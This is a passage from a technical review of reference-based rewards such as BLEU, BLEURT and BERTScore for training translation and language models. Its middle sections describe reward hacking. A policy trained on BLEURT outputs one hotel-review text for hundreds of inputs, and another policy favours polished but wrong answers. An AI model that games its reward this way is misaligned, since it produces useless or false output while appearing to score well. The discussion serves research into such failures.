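The human ratings cover one language pair and barely changed. Wu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match human judgments of quality. The second reason can be roughly checked against an older phrase-based system, which had a BLEU of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87. Between that system and the neural one, ratings rose by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, the refinement should have added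 about 0.14 rating points. However, the rate may not hold for two versions of the same network, and the ratings are given without margins of error. Because of this doubt about the refinement's benefit, Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

The decoder, which searches for the best translation, had two adjustable settings, one to discourage overly short translations and one to discourage leaving parts of the source untranslated. On the English–French development set, tuning these settings raised the starting model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU but the refined policy only from 32.0 to 32.2. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points without the settings and 0.8 with them. Wu and colleagues infer that the policy had already learned to translate the whole sentence and no more. A correct translation has to do this, so it isn't mimicry of the reference, even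 though it brings the output closer to the reference's length.

### Minimum risk training

Much of the later work uses minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation. The risk is the expected loss of a translation, and the loss can be any score with its sign reversed, such as negative BLEU. Nobody can list all possible translations, so the trainer samples a set S of candidates for each source sentence (Shen and colleagues took up to 100) and rescales their probabilities P so that they sum to 1:

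Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α, summed over all y′ in S

risk = −Σ Q(y) × r(y), summed over all y in S

Here r(y) is the candidate's score against the reference, and α controls how strongly Q concentrates on the probable candidates. In an example from Shen and colleagues, three candidates score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. If Q assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk is −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83.

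Differentiating the risk shows how close the method is to GRPO. The push on each candidate is proportional to

Q(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average score weighted by Q. In the example r̄ starts at 0.50, so the first candidate gets 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10, the second −0.10, and the third nothing. As in GRPO, candidates compete with each other, but without the division by the standard deviation.

In the original version, Shen and colleagues put the reference itself among the candidates. It matches itself perfectly, so training makes its exact words more likely, and the policy in effect receives the text. Later implementations often leave the reference out because it may be so unlike anything the policy would write that learning it disturbs the rest of what the policy has learned.

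### Does the reward do anything?

Results with BLEU rewards were mixed. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, reported a record result on Chinese–English translation but called the training unstable. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes improvements over strong systems as hard to get.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the reward was responsible even for the gains. When they trained a German–English system further with a BLEU reward, its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score rose to 30.72.

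Choshen and colleagues' explanation is that training raised the probability of words that were already likely, which they call the peakiness effect. Suppose the policy gives its most likely word at some point in a sentence a probability of 0.8, and every word earns a reward of 1. Four times out of five, the policy samples that word, and the update raises the word's score inside the network by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The fifth time, it samples another word, and the score falls by an amount proportional to 0.8. The average change is zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8), but training rarely returns to the same point in the same sentence more than a few times, so most points only get the small push upward. After training on BLEU, the entropy of the policy's word choices (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across words) had dropped from 3.45 to 2.82.

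They also argue that a reward can rarely promote a correct word that the policy ranks low, because the policy hardly ever samples it. In their simulations, the correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. When their translation system's first choice was not the reference's word, the reference's word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. If such training works this way, a policy learns very little from the references, whether good habits or bad.

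Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments on TED subtitles. They used two starting models. One was trained on the same subtitles with SFT. The other was trained on data for WMT15, a contest in translating mainly news, so the subtitles were new to it.

| Training | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, new data |
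|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| SFT on the new references | – | 29.38 |

No reward improved the policy much on data it had already learned from. This fits the small gain that Choshen and colleagues saw, since they also refined their system on its original training data. On new data, the BLEU reward helped a great deal and the constant reward was useless. The constant reward made the policy more peaked than any other run, so peakiness can't be what raised the score. Kiegeland and Kreutzer point out that the earlier experiments had left out standard techniques such as subtracting the average reward. They do not explain why a constant reward helped in the earlier experiments but not in their own, but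 their results refute the general suspicion that rewards make no difference.

Minimum risk training recovered 6.7 of the 9.0 points that SFT gained on the new data, without placing the references among the candidates. Scores alone moved the policy most of the way toward the wording of TED subtitles. The test talks were not in the training data, so the policy must have learned something that the references share.

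The policy may have learned to mimic the references, or it may have learned to translate talks, which use different vocabulary and a more spoken style than news. BLEU was both the reward and the test metric, and its scores are consistent with either explanation.

### Translations that score well against anything

Learned metrics seemed to offer a better reward than BLEU because they agree more closely with human ratings. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them as rewards in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained translation systems in six language directions by SFT, then applied minimum risk training with one metric at a time while tracking the others.

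One of the metrics was BLEURT, a network that takes a translation and a reference, but not the source sentence, and returns a score modeled on human ratings. In the English–German run, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to practically zero. The policy had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German text, which praises a hotel's location twice and describes the staff as obliging and "hilfehilfsbereit", a garbled word like "helphelpful". It produced a near-identical version for another 386.

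Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. Its BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

The policy was exploiting the judge rather than copying, since its text shares almost nothing with the references used to score it. The hotel theme comes from the training data, which contains many reviews with lines such as "The room was clean and comfortable." Their frequency made the text easy for the policy to find. But the text's score came from a flaw in BLEURT, because a hotel review does not resemble "123". Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's own training data, which drew on translation corpora and added synthetic examples, made it lenient toward such text.

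BARTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given another, failed differently. The German–English policy trained on it repeatedly wrote "Mallorca!". With a version that measured only how well the output predicts the reference, the policy found suffixes it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score. Yan and colleagues think a metric of this design favors text that is easy to generate.

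Other metrics were more robust. COMET and one version of UniTE use the source sentence as well as the reference. The table shows how much each metric changed in the English–German runs, from the start of minimum risk training to the point where the rewarded metric peaked. Some changes exceed 100% because COMET and UniTE scores can be negative.

| Reward | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE (reference only) |
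|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BLEURT | −100% | +15% | −435% | −423% |
| COMET | −15% | +2% | +13% | +11% |
| UniTE (source and reference) | −39% | −2% | −4% | +22% |

When trained on COMET or UniTE, the policy moved away from the references' wording. Yan and colleagues suggest that it kept the meaning but chose other words, though no human ratings settle this. Their explanation is plausible for COMET, because training on it raised all the learned metrics. It is less convincing for UniTE, because training on it raised UniTE's own scores but lowered BLEURT and COMET. Agreement between COMET and UniTE is also weak evidence, because both build on the same pretrained network and the study found that metrics with a common base tend to move together.

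Adding the supervised loss, at 40% to 60% of the total, stopped the universal translations. So did combining BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, a metric that compares the words of the two texts through a neural network. With either combination, the policy again wrote a different translation for almost every sentence. A text that scores well by exploiting one metric's weaknesses rarely scores well on a metric with different weaknesses.

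### Failures under BLEU and under learned metrics

Training on BLEU or GLEU did not produce unreadable translations in any of these experiments. The reported failures were that raters did not notice one gain, another disappeared on the test set, and a constant reward matched a third. Only training on learned metrics produced high-scoring text unrelated to the source, which happened with BARTScore and with BLEURT when translating out of English.

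This is unsurprising because BLEU rewards word sequences shared with the reference. References for different sentences share few sequences of several words, so a single text cannot match them all. A learned metric has no such built-in limit and can give almost any score to text unlike its training data.

However, nobody in these experiments optimized BLEU as heavily as BLEURT. Yan and colleagues selected their starting models by BLEU, and when they trained further on it, the score peaked within 200 steps in all six translation directions, whereas the disastrous English–German run on BLEURT lasted 5,750 steps. Google kept some of the supervised loss throughout training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer report the largest gain, 6.7 points, but they give only BLEU scores, which don't show how the translations read.

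### Large language models as translators

Current systems apply GRPO to pretrained language models, and several of them mix metrics as Yan and colleagues recommended. The overview in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) includes one that combines BLEU with COMET-Kiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) uses the reward

r = r(RM) + 0.05 × BLEU + r(format)

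where r(RM) comes from a learned reward model and usually lies between −3 and 3, and r(format) only penalizes malformed output. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, so its term can contribute up to 5 points, nearly as much as the whole range of the reward model. If two translations of a passage differ by 10 BLEU, the one closer to the reference gains half a point. The paper describes BLEU as a stable signal that complements the learned one. In literary translation, where many good versions differ widely in wording, it is also a direct incentive to sound like the reference.

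*DeepTrans* (2025) favors a language model as the judge for literature and avoids reference-based metrics, arguing that high-quality reference translations are too hard to collect. It also argues that COMET is poorly calibrated as a reward, citing a comparison in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 translated better than DeepSeek-V3 but scored lower on COMET.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of reward. In *SSR-Zero* (2025), a model grades its own translations during training, and one variant adds COMET to the reward. The paper's English–Chinese comparison uses COMETKiwi-XXL and XCOMET-XXL, both from the COMET family, so the test is not fully independent of that variant's reward. *MT3* (2025), which trains a model to translate text in images, compares systems by BLEU and two similar metrics, chrF++ and METEOR. A policy that learned to mimic the references would score well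 on all three. Higher scores in these comparisons therefore don't establish whether readers would prefer the translations.

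## Overlap rewards on large language models

Three recent experiments used a reference-based reward to train pretrained language models to answer general questions and requests. None reported the sentence fragments that ROUGE had produced in the older summarizers, but their results differ on whether the training helps. BLEU rewards greatly improved models without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests). ROUGE-L and BERTScore rewards lowered the quality of models that already had it, at least as judged by GPT-4.

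### BLEU on untuned models

Chang and colleagues used GRPO with BLEU as the reward to train Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model first needed SFT on 50,000 examples to handle chat prompts. From the same pool of 50,000 examples, they picked the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU. People had written 45% of the references in the pool, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. Training went through the 5,000 prompts once, in 1,250 steps, with eight answers per prompt.

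The table shows average scores, out of 100, on four benchmarks of open-ended requests, with the language model gpt-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
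| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward added ten points to the 7B model's score, almost as much as using an 8B reward model trained on human preferences. A random reward added only one point and made the 3B model worse, so the gain came from BLEU and not from GRPO alone.

Whether BLEU beats SFT depends on how long SFT runs. In the main comparison, SFT makes one pass over the data, which takes far fewer steps than GRPO because GRPO generates eight answers for each prompt. With 1,250 steps, SFT did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama. Chang and colleagues say that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, these results give no reason to think that a model learns more from a BLEU reward than from imitating the same references.

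Much of the gain may come from learning to answer the prompt at all. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, the untuned 7B model wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some stray Korean. BLEU can penalize that because an unrelated text shares few word sequences with the reference. The choice of prompts also mattered. In runs with only 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest ones produced an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random ones and 33.4 for the easiest, which was slightly below the starting model. When the policy's answers already overlapped well with the references, more overlap brought no improvement.

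### Factual accuracy and human preferences

A policy that had learned only the references' phrasing should not become more accurate. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. Precision is the share of claims that the results support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, a typical number of claims for the dataset, capped at 1. The table gives the harmonic mean of the two for the 7B model, with precision in brackets.

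| Questions | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 (57.2) | 60.7 (56.0) | 60.5 (63.9) |
| LongFact | 81.6 (82.6) | 87.0 (81.6) | 89.0 (84.9) |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 (48.4) | 50.5 (45.0) | 54.2 (49.4) |

The BLEU-trained policy had the highest precision on all three sets, which is evidence against pure mimicry. But the table has no row for the starting model, so it can't show whether training on BLEU raised accuracy or only lowered it less than the alternatives did. VeriScore also doesn't test whether an answer addresses the question, and its verdicts are noisy. In a printed example, it marks the claim that Kane Tanaka is the world's oldest living person as supported, but the claim that she was still alive in October 2023 as unsupported. It also counts twice the claim that she lived through the Great Depression, once as supported and once as unsupported.

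Two annotators compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained 7B policies on 120 prompts. Both had co-authored the paper but had not set up the task or seen any outputs before. One judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model-trained policy's answer in the remaining 47.5%. Where both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The result supports the claim that the two policies are roughly equal, but it doesn't show how much either improved on the starting model.

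### "Certainly!"

After training on BLEU, the 3B policy began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 7B policy began 27.1% that way. The phrase appears in fewer than 1% of the references and is rare in the untuned Qwen models, so copying the references can't explain how often the policies use it.

Opening with an extra word and an exclamation mark that the reference lacks does not exploit BLEU either, because it can only lower n-gram precision, though the loss is tiny in an answer of several hundred words. The policies trained with the reward model similarly opened 70.6% (3B) and 35.2% (7B) of their answers with "Sure!". None of the Llama versions did this often. Chang and colleagues conclude that GRPO probably amplifies a bias from Qwen's pretraining.

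The way GRPO assigns credit may explain the "Certainly!" opener. If Qwen's pretraining data contained chat transcripts, a sample that happened to open with "Certainly!" was probably more likely to continue with a direct answer than with a programming exercise. Such a sample would get a higher BLEU score, and GRPO would give the opener the same credit as the words that earned the score. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that two different rewards produced the same kind of opener. A new verbal habit after training therefore doesn't show mimicry unless the phrase is also common in the references.

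The paper's appendix reports length and Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists, for the 7B policies across the four benchmarks.

| Training | Tokens per answer | Answers with markdown | Repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 947 | 48.3% | 20.1% |
| BLEU | 686 | 71.2% | 15.5% |
| Reward model | 554 | 90.8% | 13.2% |

The BLEU-trained policy's answers averaged 686 tokens, although no reference in the pool was longer than 512. The references' length may still have influenced the policy, because the benchmark prompts are different and some ask for long answers. On MT-Bench, the benchmark with the shortest answers, it averaged 320 tokens. SFT imitates the references directly, so its results give a rough idea of what imitation alone would produce. For all three models, the BLEU-trained policies used markdown more often than the SFT policies, which suggests that they did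 more than adopt the references' layout. But the appendix doesn't give the same statistics for the starting models or the references, so readers can't calculate a length ratio or tell how much of the formatting came from the references.

### ROUGE-L and BERTScore on tuned models

Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. They compared ROUGE-L, BERTScore, their own learned metric PrefBERT, and a reward model that needs no reference.

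BERTScore replaces exact word matching with a comparison of meanings. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the word's context. Cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The score is then

recall = average, over the reference's words, of the highest similarity to any word in the answer

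precision = average, over the answer's words, of the highest similarity to any word in the reference

BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), BERTScore agrees with human judgments better than BLEU and ROUGE do, especially for paraphrases. BERTScore would give "reduces" credit for matching "lowers". But it would probably give "raises" credit too, because "raises" and "lowers" occur in similar contexts, so the wrong answer about blood pressure from the first section would still score well.

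The training set had about 29,500 prompts from ELI5, Alpaca and LongForm, with references averaging 185 words. The ELI5 references are Reddit users' explanations, and the Alpaca references come from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The LongForm references are passages from web pages and other human-written documents, and a language model later wrote an instruction to match each one. GPT-4 rated the trained policies' answers from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers from the 3B policies on the same scale.

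| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| SFT | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 |

Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward lowered GPT-4's ratings of both models. The 1.5B model's share of answers rated 4 or 5 fell sharply, from 38.9% to 8.8% with ROUGE-L and to 6.5% with BERTScore. The ratings fell even though GPT-4's prompt included the reference, which might have favored policies trained to produce answers close to references.

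The human raters saw no such loss in the 3B model. They rated the ROUGE-L and BERTScore policies slightly above the starting model, but the margins are too small to mean much. No human rated the 1.5B policies, where GPT-4 found the large drop. The human figures are also inconsistent, because PrefBERT's overall rating (3.36) is lower than all three of the dataset ratings it should average (3.5 to 3.6). Human raters and GPT-4 disagreed most about the reward model's policy, which wrote 710 words per answer.

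The 3B answers allow a rough test for mimicry, because here the paper gives figures for the starting model as well.

| 3B policy | Words per answer | Answers with markdown | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 194 | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| SFT | 146 | 16.0% | 8.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 21.9% | 8.6% |
| BERTScore | 180 | 24.0% | 4.6% |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 81.3% | 4.3% |

Under ROUGE-L and BERTScore rewards, the policy moved toward the SFT policy in length and formatting. The length ratio fell from 1.05 to about 0.98, though only a small change was possible. These shifts are consistent with mild mimicry of plain, fairly short references. ROUGE-L also nearly doubled repetition, a weakness that extractive summarizers had shown too. SFT had a similar effect, so the repetition could come from either the references or the metric.

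*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) credits metrics that compare meaning with greatly reducing reward hacking (the exploitation of a reward), because they stopped models from piling up relevant words without fluent context. Weaker models had that problem. The printed answers from the ROUGE-L policy are fluent, but Li and colleagues criticize them as generic. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, the ROUGE-L and BERTScore policies defined each one instead.

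*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also found BERTScore to be a weak training signal. It trains a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations, using pairs of better and worse attempts. Training on pairs chosen by BERTScore hardly changed BERTScore and slightly lowered separate scores for preserving the text's gist and its details. Training on pairs chosen by a language-model judge raised both of those scores substantially but lowered BERTScore.

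### What PrefBERT rewarded

PrefBERT raised GPT-4's ratings of both models, and the 3B policy achieved this by moving away from the references rather than mimicking them. Its answers were about 1.4 times as long as the references, and 81% contained markdown. It is hard to say whether the policy improved or learned to exploit PrefBERT.

Human raters gave the PrefBERT-trained policy the highest rating of the 3B policies and often praised its readability. Li and colleagues also say that it obeyed limits such as "explain in 2 sentences" more reliably than the starting model did. But PrefBERT receives only the reference and the answer, not the question, and some of the printed examples suggest that it rewards polish over accuracy. One prompt asks who Jagadeesh Kanna is. The reference, written by a larger Qwen model, and the starting model's answer both describe him as a film actor. The PrefBERT-trained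 policy writes "Certainly! Exploring Jagadeesh Kanna reveals him as a pioneering figure in Indian tech entrepreneurship" and credits him with founding an online furniture store. Li and colleagues present this answer as an example of better instruction following and praise its depth and context, although it contradicts the reference on the only fact the user asked for. If the raters judged other answers the same way, their preference for the PrefBERT-trained policy is weak evidence that its answers are correct.

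### BLEU as a baseline

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran BLEU as a baseline for their method, which splits each reference into separate checks of content and style. They had GPT-4o-mini write all the references and trained on 10,000 prompts. The scores are averages over three runs and five benchmarks of open-ended requests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
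|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| SFT | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |

The results for the two untuned Qwen models resemble those in Chang and colleagues' experiments. BLEU brought a large gain, and SFT brought a larger one when it ran for more than one pass over the data (three here). The reward model beat BLEU by 5.0 and 5.7 points, wider margins than in their experiments.

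One example in the paper shows that BLEU can miss a factual error. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the SFT version of the 3B model correctly answered in one sentence that the company became Meta Platforms in 2021. The BLEU-trained version wrote a long, fluent paragraph that began with "No" and then said the company had announced plans for a new name. The version trained with the reward model also answered "No", so the error isn't specific to BLEU.

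RLPR also rewards closeness to the reference, but it uses the policy's own probabilities. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this type of reward as the average probability the policy gives to the tokens of the reference answer after writing out its reasoning. Averaging matters for long references. If the policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole text is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while the average is still 0.5.

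A reward of this kind can pass the reference's words to the policy directly, which BLEU cannot do. Write p for the prompt, z for the reasoning, a* for the reference and π for the policy's probabilities. If the reward is log π(a* | p, z), the gradient of the expected reward is the average over sampled z of

log π(a* | p, z) × ∇ log π(z | p) + ∇ log π(a* | p, z)

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes useful reasoning more likely. The second is SFT on the reference. An average-probability reward has a similar second term. If the RLPR baseline kept that term, that would explain why its scores are within a point of SFT's for all three models.

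### Does the direction depend on the references?

An overlap reward may pull the policy toward its references, which would reconcile these results. It would improve an untuned model, whose answers are worse than the references, and make a tuned model worse if its answers are already better. None of the three papers tests this explanation, so it is an inference from comparing them.

If this is right, overlap rewards should change quality in the same direction as SFT, which pulls the model toward the same references more directly. The table shows the change from the starting model, using the 1,250-step version of SFT for Chang and colleagues. GPT-4 gave the ratings reported by Li and colleagues, on a scale of 1 to 5.

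| Experiment | Starting model | Change with SFT | Change with overlap reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | +11.5 | +10.3 (BLEU) |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | +7.6 | +3.7 (BLEU) |
| Chang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | +3.0 | +3.1 (BLEU) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | +17.1 | +14.2 (BLEU) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | +24.7 | +20.0 (BLEU) |
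| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +2.2 | −1.5 (BLEU) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −0.64 | −0.59 (ROUGE-L), −0.74 (BERTScore) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −1.00 | −0.22 (ROUGE-L), −0.10 (BERTScore) |

The direction matches in seven of the eight rows. The choice of metric seems to matter less than the starting model and the references, because BERTScore also worked well in Chang and colleagues' setting. With five references per prompt, it brought the untuned 7B model to 44.2, the same score as BLEU.

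The quality of the references also helps explain where Li and colleagues found the biggest losses. They describe many of the Reddit answers as casual, low in quality or wrong, and report that the SFT policy sometimes replied "I don't know". On the Reddit questions, the 1.5B model's score fell from 3.61 to 2.18 with SFT, 2.66 with ROUGE-L and 2.34 with BERTScore. On Alpaca, its score fell by only 0.11 points with SFT, but by about 0.4 with both ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Becoming more like the references can't fully explain these larger drops, unless habits from the Reddit answers had spread to the other prompts.

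The tuned Llama model is a clearer exception. SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers improved it, so a pull toward similar answers should have improved it too, but the BLEU reward lowered its average score. BLEU did achieve part of SFT's gain on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, raising the score from 34.3 to 39.6, while SFT raised it to 46.9. BLEU's losses came mainly from two benchmarks that test explicit constraints, such as a required format. On IFEval, where a program, not a judge, checks compliance, BLEU lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 69.2%, while SFT lowered it only to 75.6%. Breaking one constraint may change only a few n-grams, so a BLEU reward does little to preserve the policy's existing ability to follow them.

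Noise in the reward may also have lowered scores. With a purely random reward, the tuned Llama model fell from 40.9 to 12.7, while the untuned Qwen models, whose scores had little room to fall, stayed about the same. A small difference in BLEU between two fluent answers of several hundred words may reflect only chance phrasing, and GRPO turns even small differences into full-sized updates. This would also explain the unexpected losses on Alpaca. Li and colleagues similarly suspect that a weak training signal made their ROUGE-L and BERTScore policies vague. The pull toward the references is therefore probably only part of the explanation. It accounts well for the gains of untuned models but less well for the losses of tuned ones.

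Reference quality also has to be judged separately here from the strength of the model that wrote the references. Chang and colleagues trained the 7B model on 1,000 prompts with references from five different models. References from the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led to an average of 41.9, about the same as the much stronger Claude-3.7-Sonnet (42.4) and DeepSeek-V3 (41.2). References from Gemini-2.5-Pro, the highest-ranked of the five on a public leaderboard, led to only 34.6, hardly better than no training.

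Length is the likely reason. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy was limited to 512 during training. Because of BLEU's brevity penalty, lengthening an answer from 256 to 512 tokens would have raised the reward almost regardless of content. The paper doesn't report how long this policy's answers were. The policy scored below the starting model on two of the four benchmarks, MT-Bench (60.3 against 63.5) and the first Arena-Hard set (10.1 against 16.2), and above it on the other two, the second Arena-Hard set (6.3 against 5.6) and WildBench (61.8 against 51.8).

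An experiment could settle the matter by training one tuned model twice on the same prompts, once with references better than its own answers and once with worse ones, and having people rate the results. Almost all the scores here come from language-model judges, which often favor long and heavily formatted answers. The two studies that used human raters drew them from their own authors.

The runs were also short. All three experiments made only one pass over their prompts, and the ROUGE-L reward in Li and colleagues' 3B run rose by just 0.05. The translation system that ended up praising a hotel in response to every input had trained for 5,750 steps, more than four times as many as Chang and colleagues' BLEU runs. The lack of a similar collapse in those runs is therefore weak evidence about what longer training on BLEU would do.

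## Splitting the reference into content and style checks

BLEU gives a shared run of words the same credit whether it states a fact or is just a habit of phrasing. Jiang and colleagues, who used BLEU as a baseline, designed reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), which scores the two separately. Half the reward is for the reference's content and half for its style, so the method deliberately encourages the policy to match the references' length and layout.

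### Two rewards from one reference

Before training, GPT-4o-mini turns each reference into a set of checks.

1. It reads the question alone and lists the key points that an answer must address.
2. For each key point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. On average, the keywords make up about 15% of the reference.
3. It writes three to six short Python functions, each testing one measurable feature of the reference's style, such as its word count, number of paragraphs, or use of headings and lists. Each function allows some tolerance, returns true or false, and has a weight. The weights add up to 1.

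During training, a program searches the policy's answer for the keywords and runs the style functions:

content = average over key points of LCS(K, K′) / max(|K|, |K′|)

style = sum of the weights of the checks that the answer passes

reward = (content + style) / 2

K is the list of keyword matches for a key point in the reference, and K′ is the corresponding list for the answer. Both lists keep order and repetitions. LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, as in ROUGE-L, but counted in keywords instead of words. Each prompt has three references, and the best match among them is used for each key point.

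The generated checks are not always reliable, so Jiang and colleagues ran them on the references themselves. They dropped a prompt only if its reference scored below 0.7 on both content and style.

For example, the reference might be "The drug lowers blood pressure in adults. Side effects include dizziness and a dry cough." The keywords might be "lowers" and "blood pressure" for the drug's effect, and "dizziness" and "dry cough" for its side effects. The style checks might test for 10 to 25 words (weight 0.5), a single paragraph (0.3) and no bullet points (0.2).

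| Answer | Correct? | Content | Style | Reward | Share of keywords found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug raises blood pressure in adults. Side effects include dizziness and a dry cough. | no | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Adults who take it see their blood pressure fall, though some get a dry cough or dizziness. | yes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A list of 60 words that goes through all four keywords twice, in order | yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

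The second answer loses half the credit for the first key point because it lacks "lowers", and half for the second because it names the side effects in the opposite order. The wrong answer therefore still scores higher than a correct paraphrase, as it did under ROUGE-L. Additional references reduce this problem if one of them uses the paraphrase's words. The third answer shows why the formula divides by the length of the longer list, since repeating the keywords doubles |K′| and halves the content score.

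### Results and ablations

The table shows average scores on the same five benchmarks as the BLEU comparison. The checklist reward is Jiang and colleagues' version of a method described below.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| Checklist reward | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
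| RLVRR, 10,000 prompts | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

RLVRR beat SFT on the same prompts by 3 to 4 points and was slightly ahead of SFT with ten times as many examples. It also improved the tuned Llama model by 5.4 points, whereas BLEU had made it worse. On IFEval, the benchmark that BLEU had hurt most, that model's accuracy rose slightly, to 77.7%. Both runs used references written by GPT-4o-mini, so the earlier decline probably came from BLEU rather than the references.

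Most of these scores come from GPT-4.1-mini, which may favor the style of references written by another OpenAI model. Tests with exact answers are less prone to this bias, and the 3B model's results on them are mixed. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 75.6% to 85.7%. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 54.0% to 60.6%, but a random reward also raised it to 59.7%. Scores for general knowledge and programming changed by about a point or less.

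Jiang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method, again with the 3B model.

| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| Keywords chosen without key points | 30.2 |
| Style checks without weights | 29.9 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Content reward = share of keywords found | 17.8 |

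The policy rewarded only on the style checks scored about 7 points higher than the one given a random reward, so matching the references' length and layout was enough to raise the scores. Some of that gain may be real improvement, as it probably was when the untuned models were trained with BLEU as the reward.

Adding the style reward to the content reward raised scores by another 2.8 points, mainly on benchmarks where a judge grades or compares whole answers. Arena-Hard rose from 28.5 to 35.3 and AlpacaEval 2 from 19.6 to 23.7. The gain was only about one point on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows instructions. This pattern is consistent with the style reward mostly making answers more attractive to judges, though a clear layout can also help readers.

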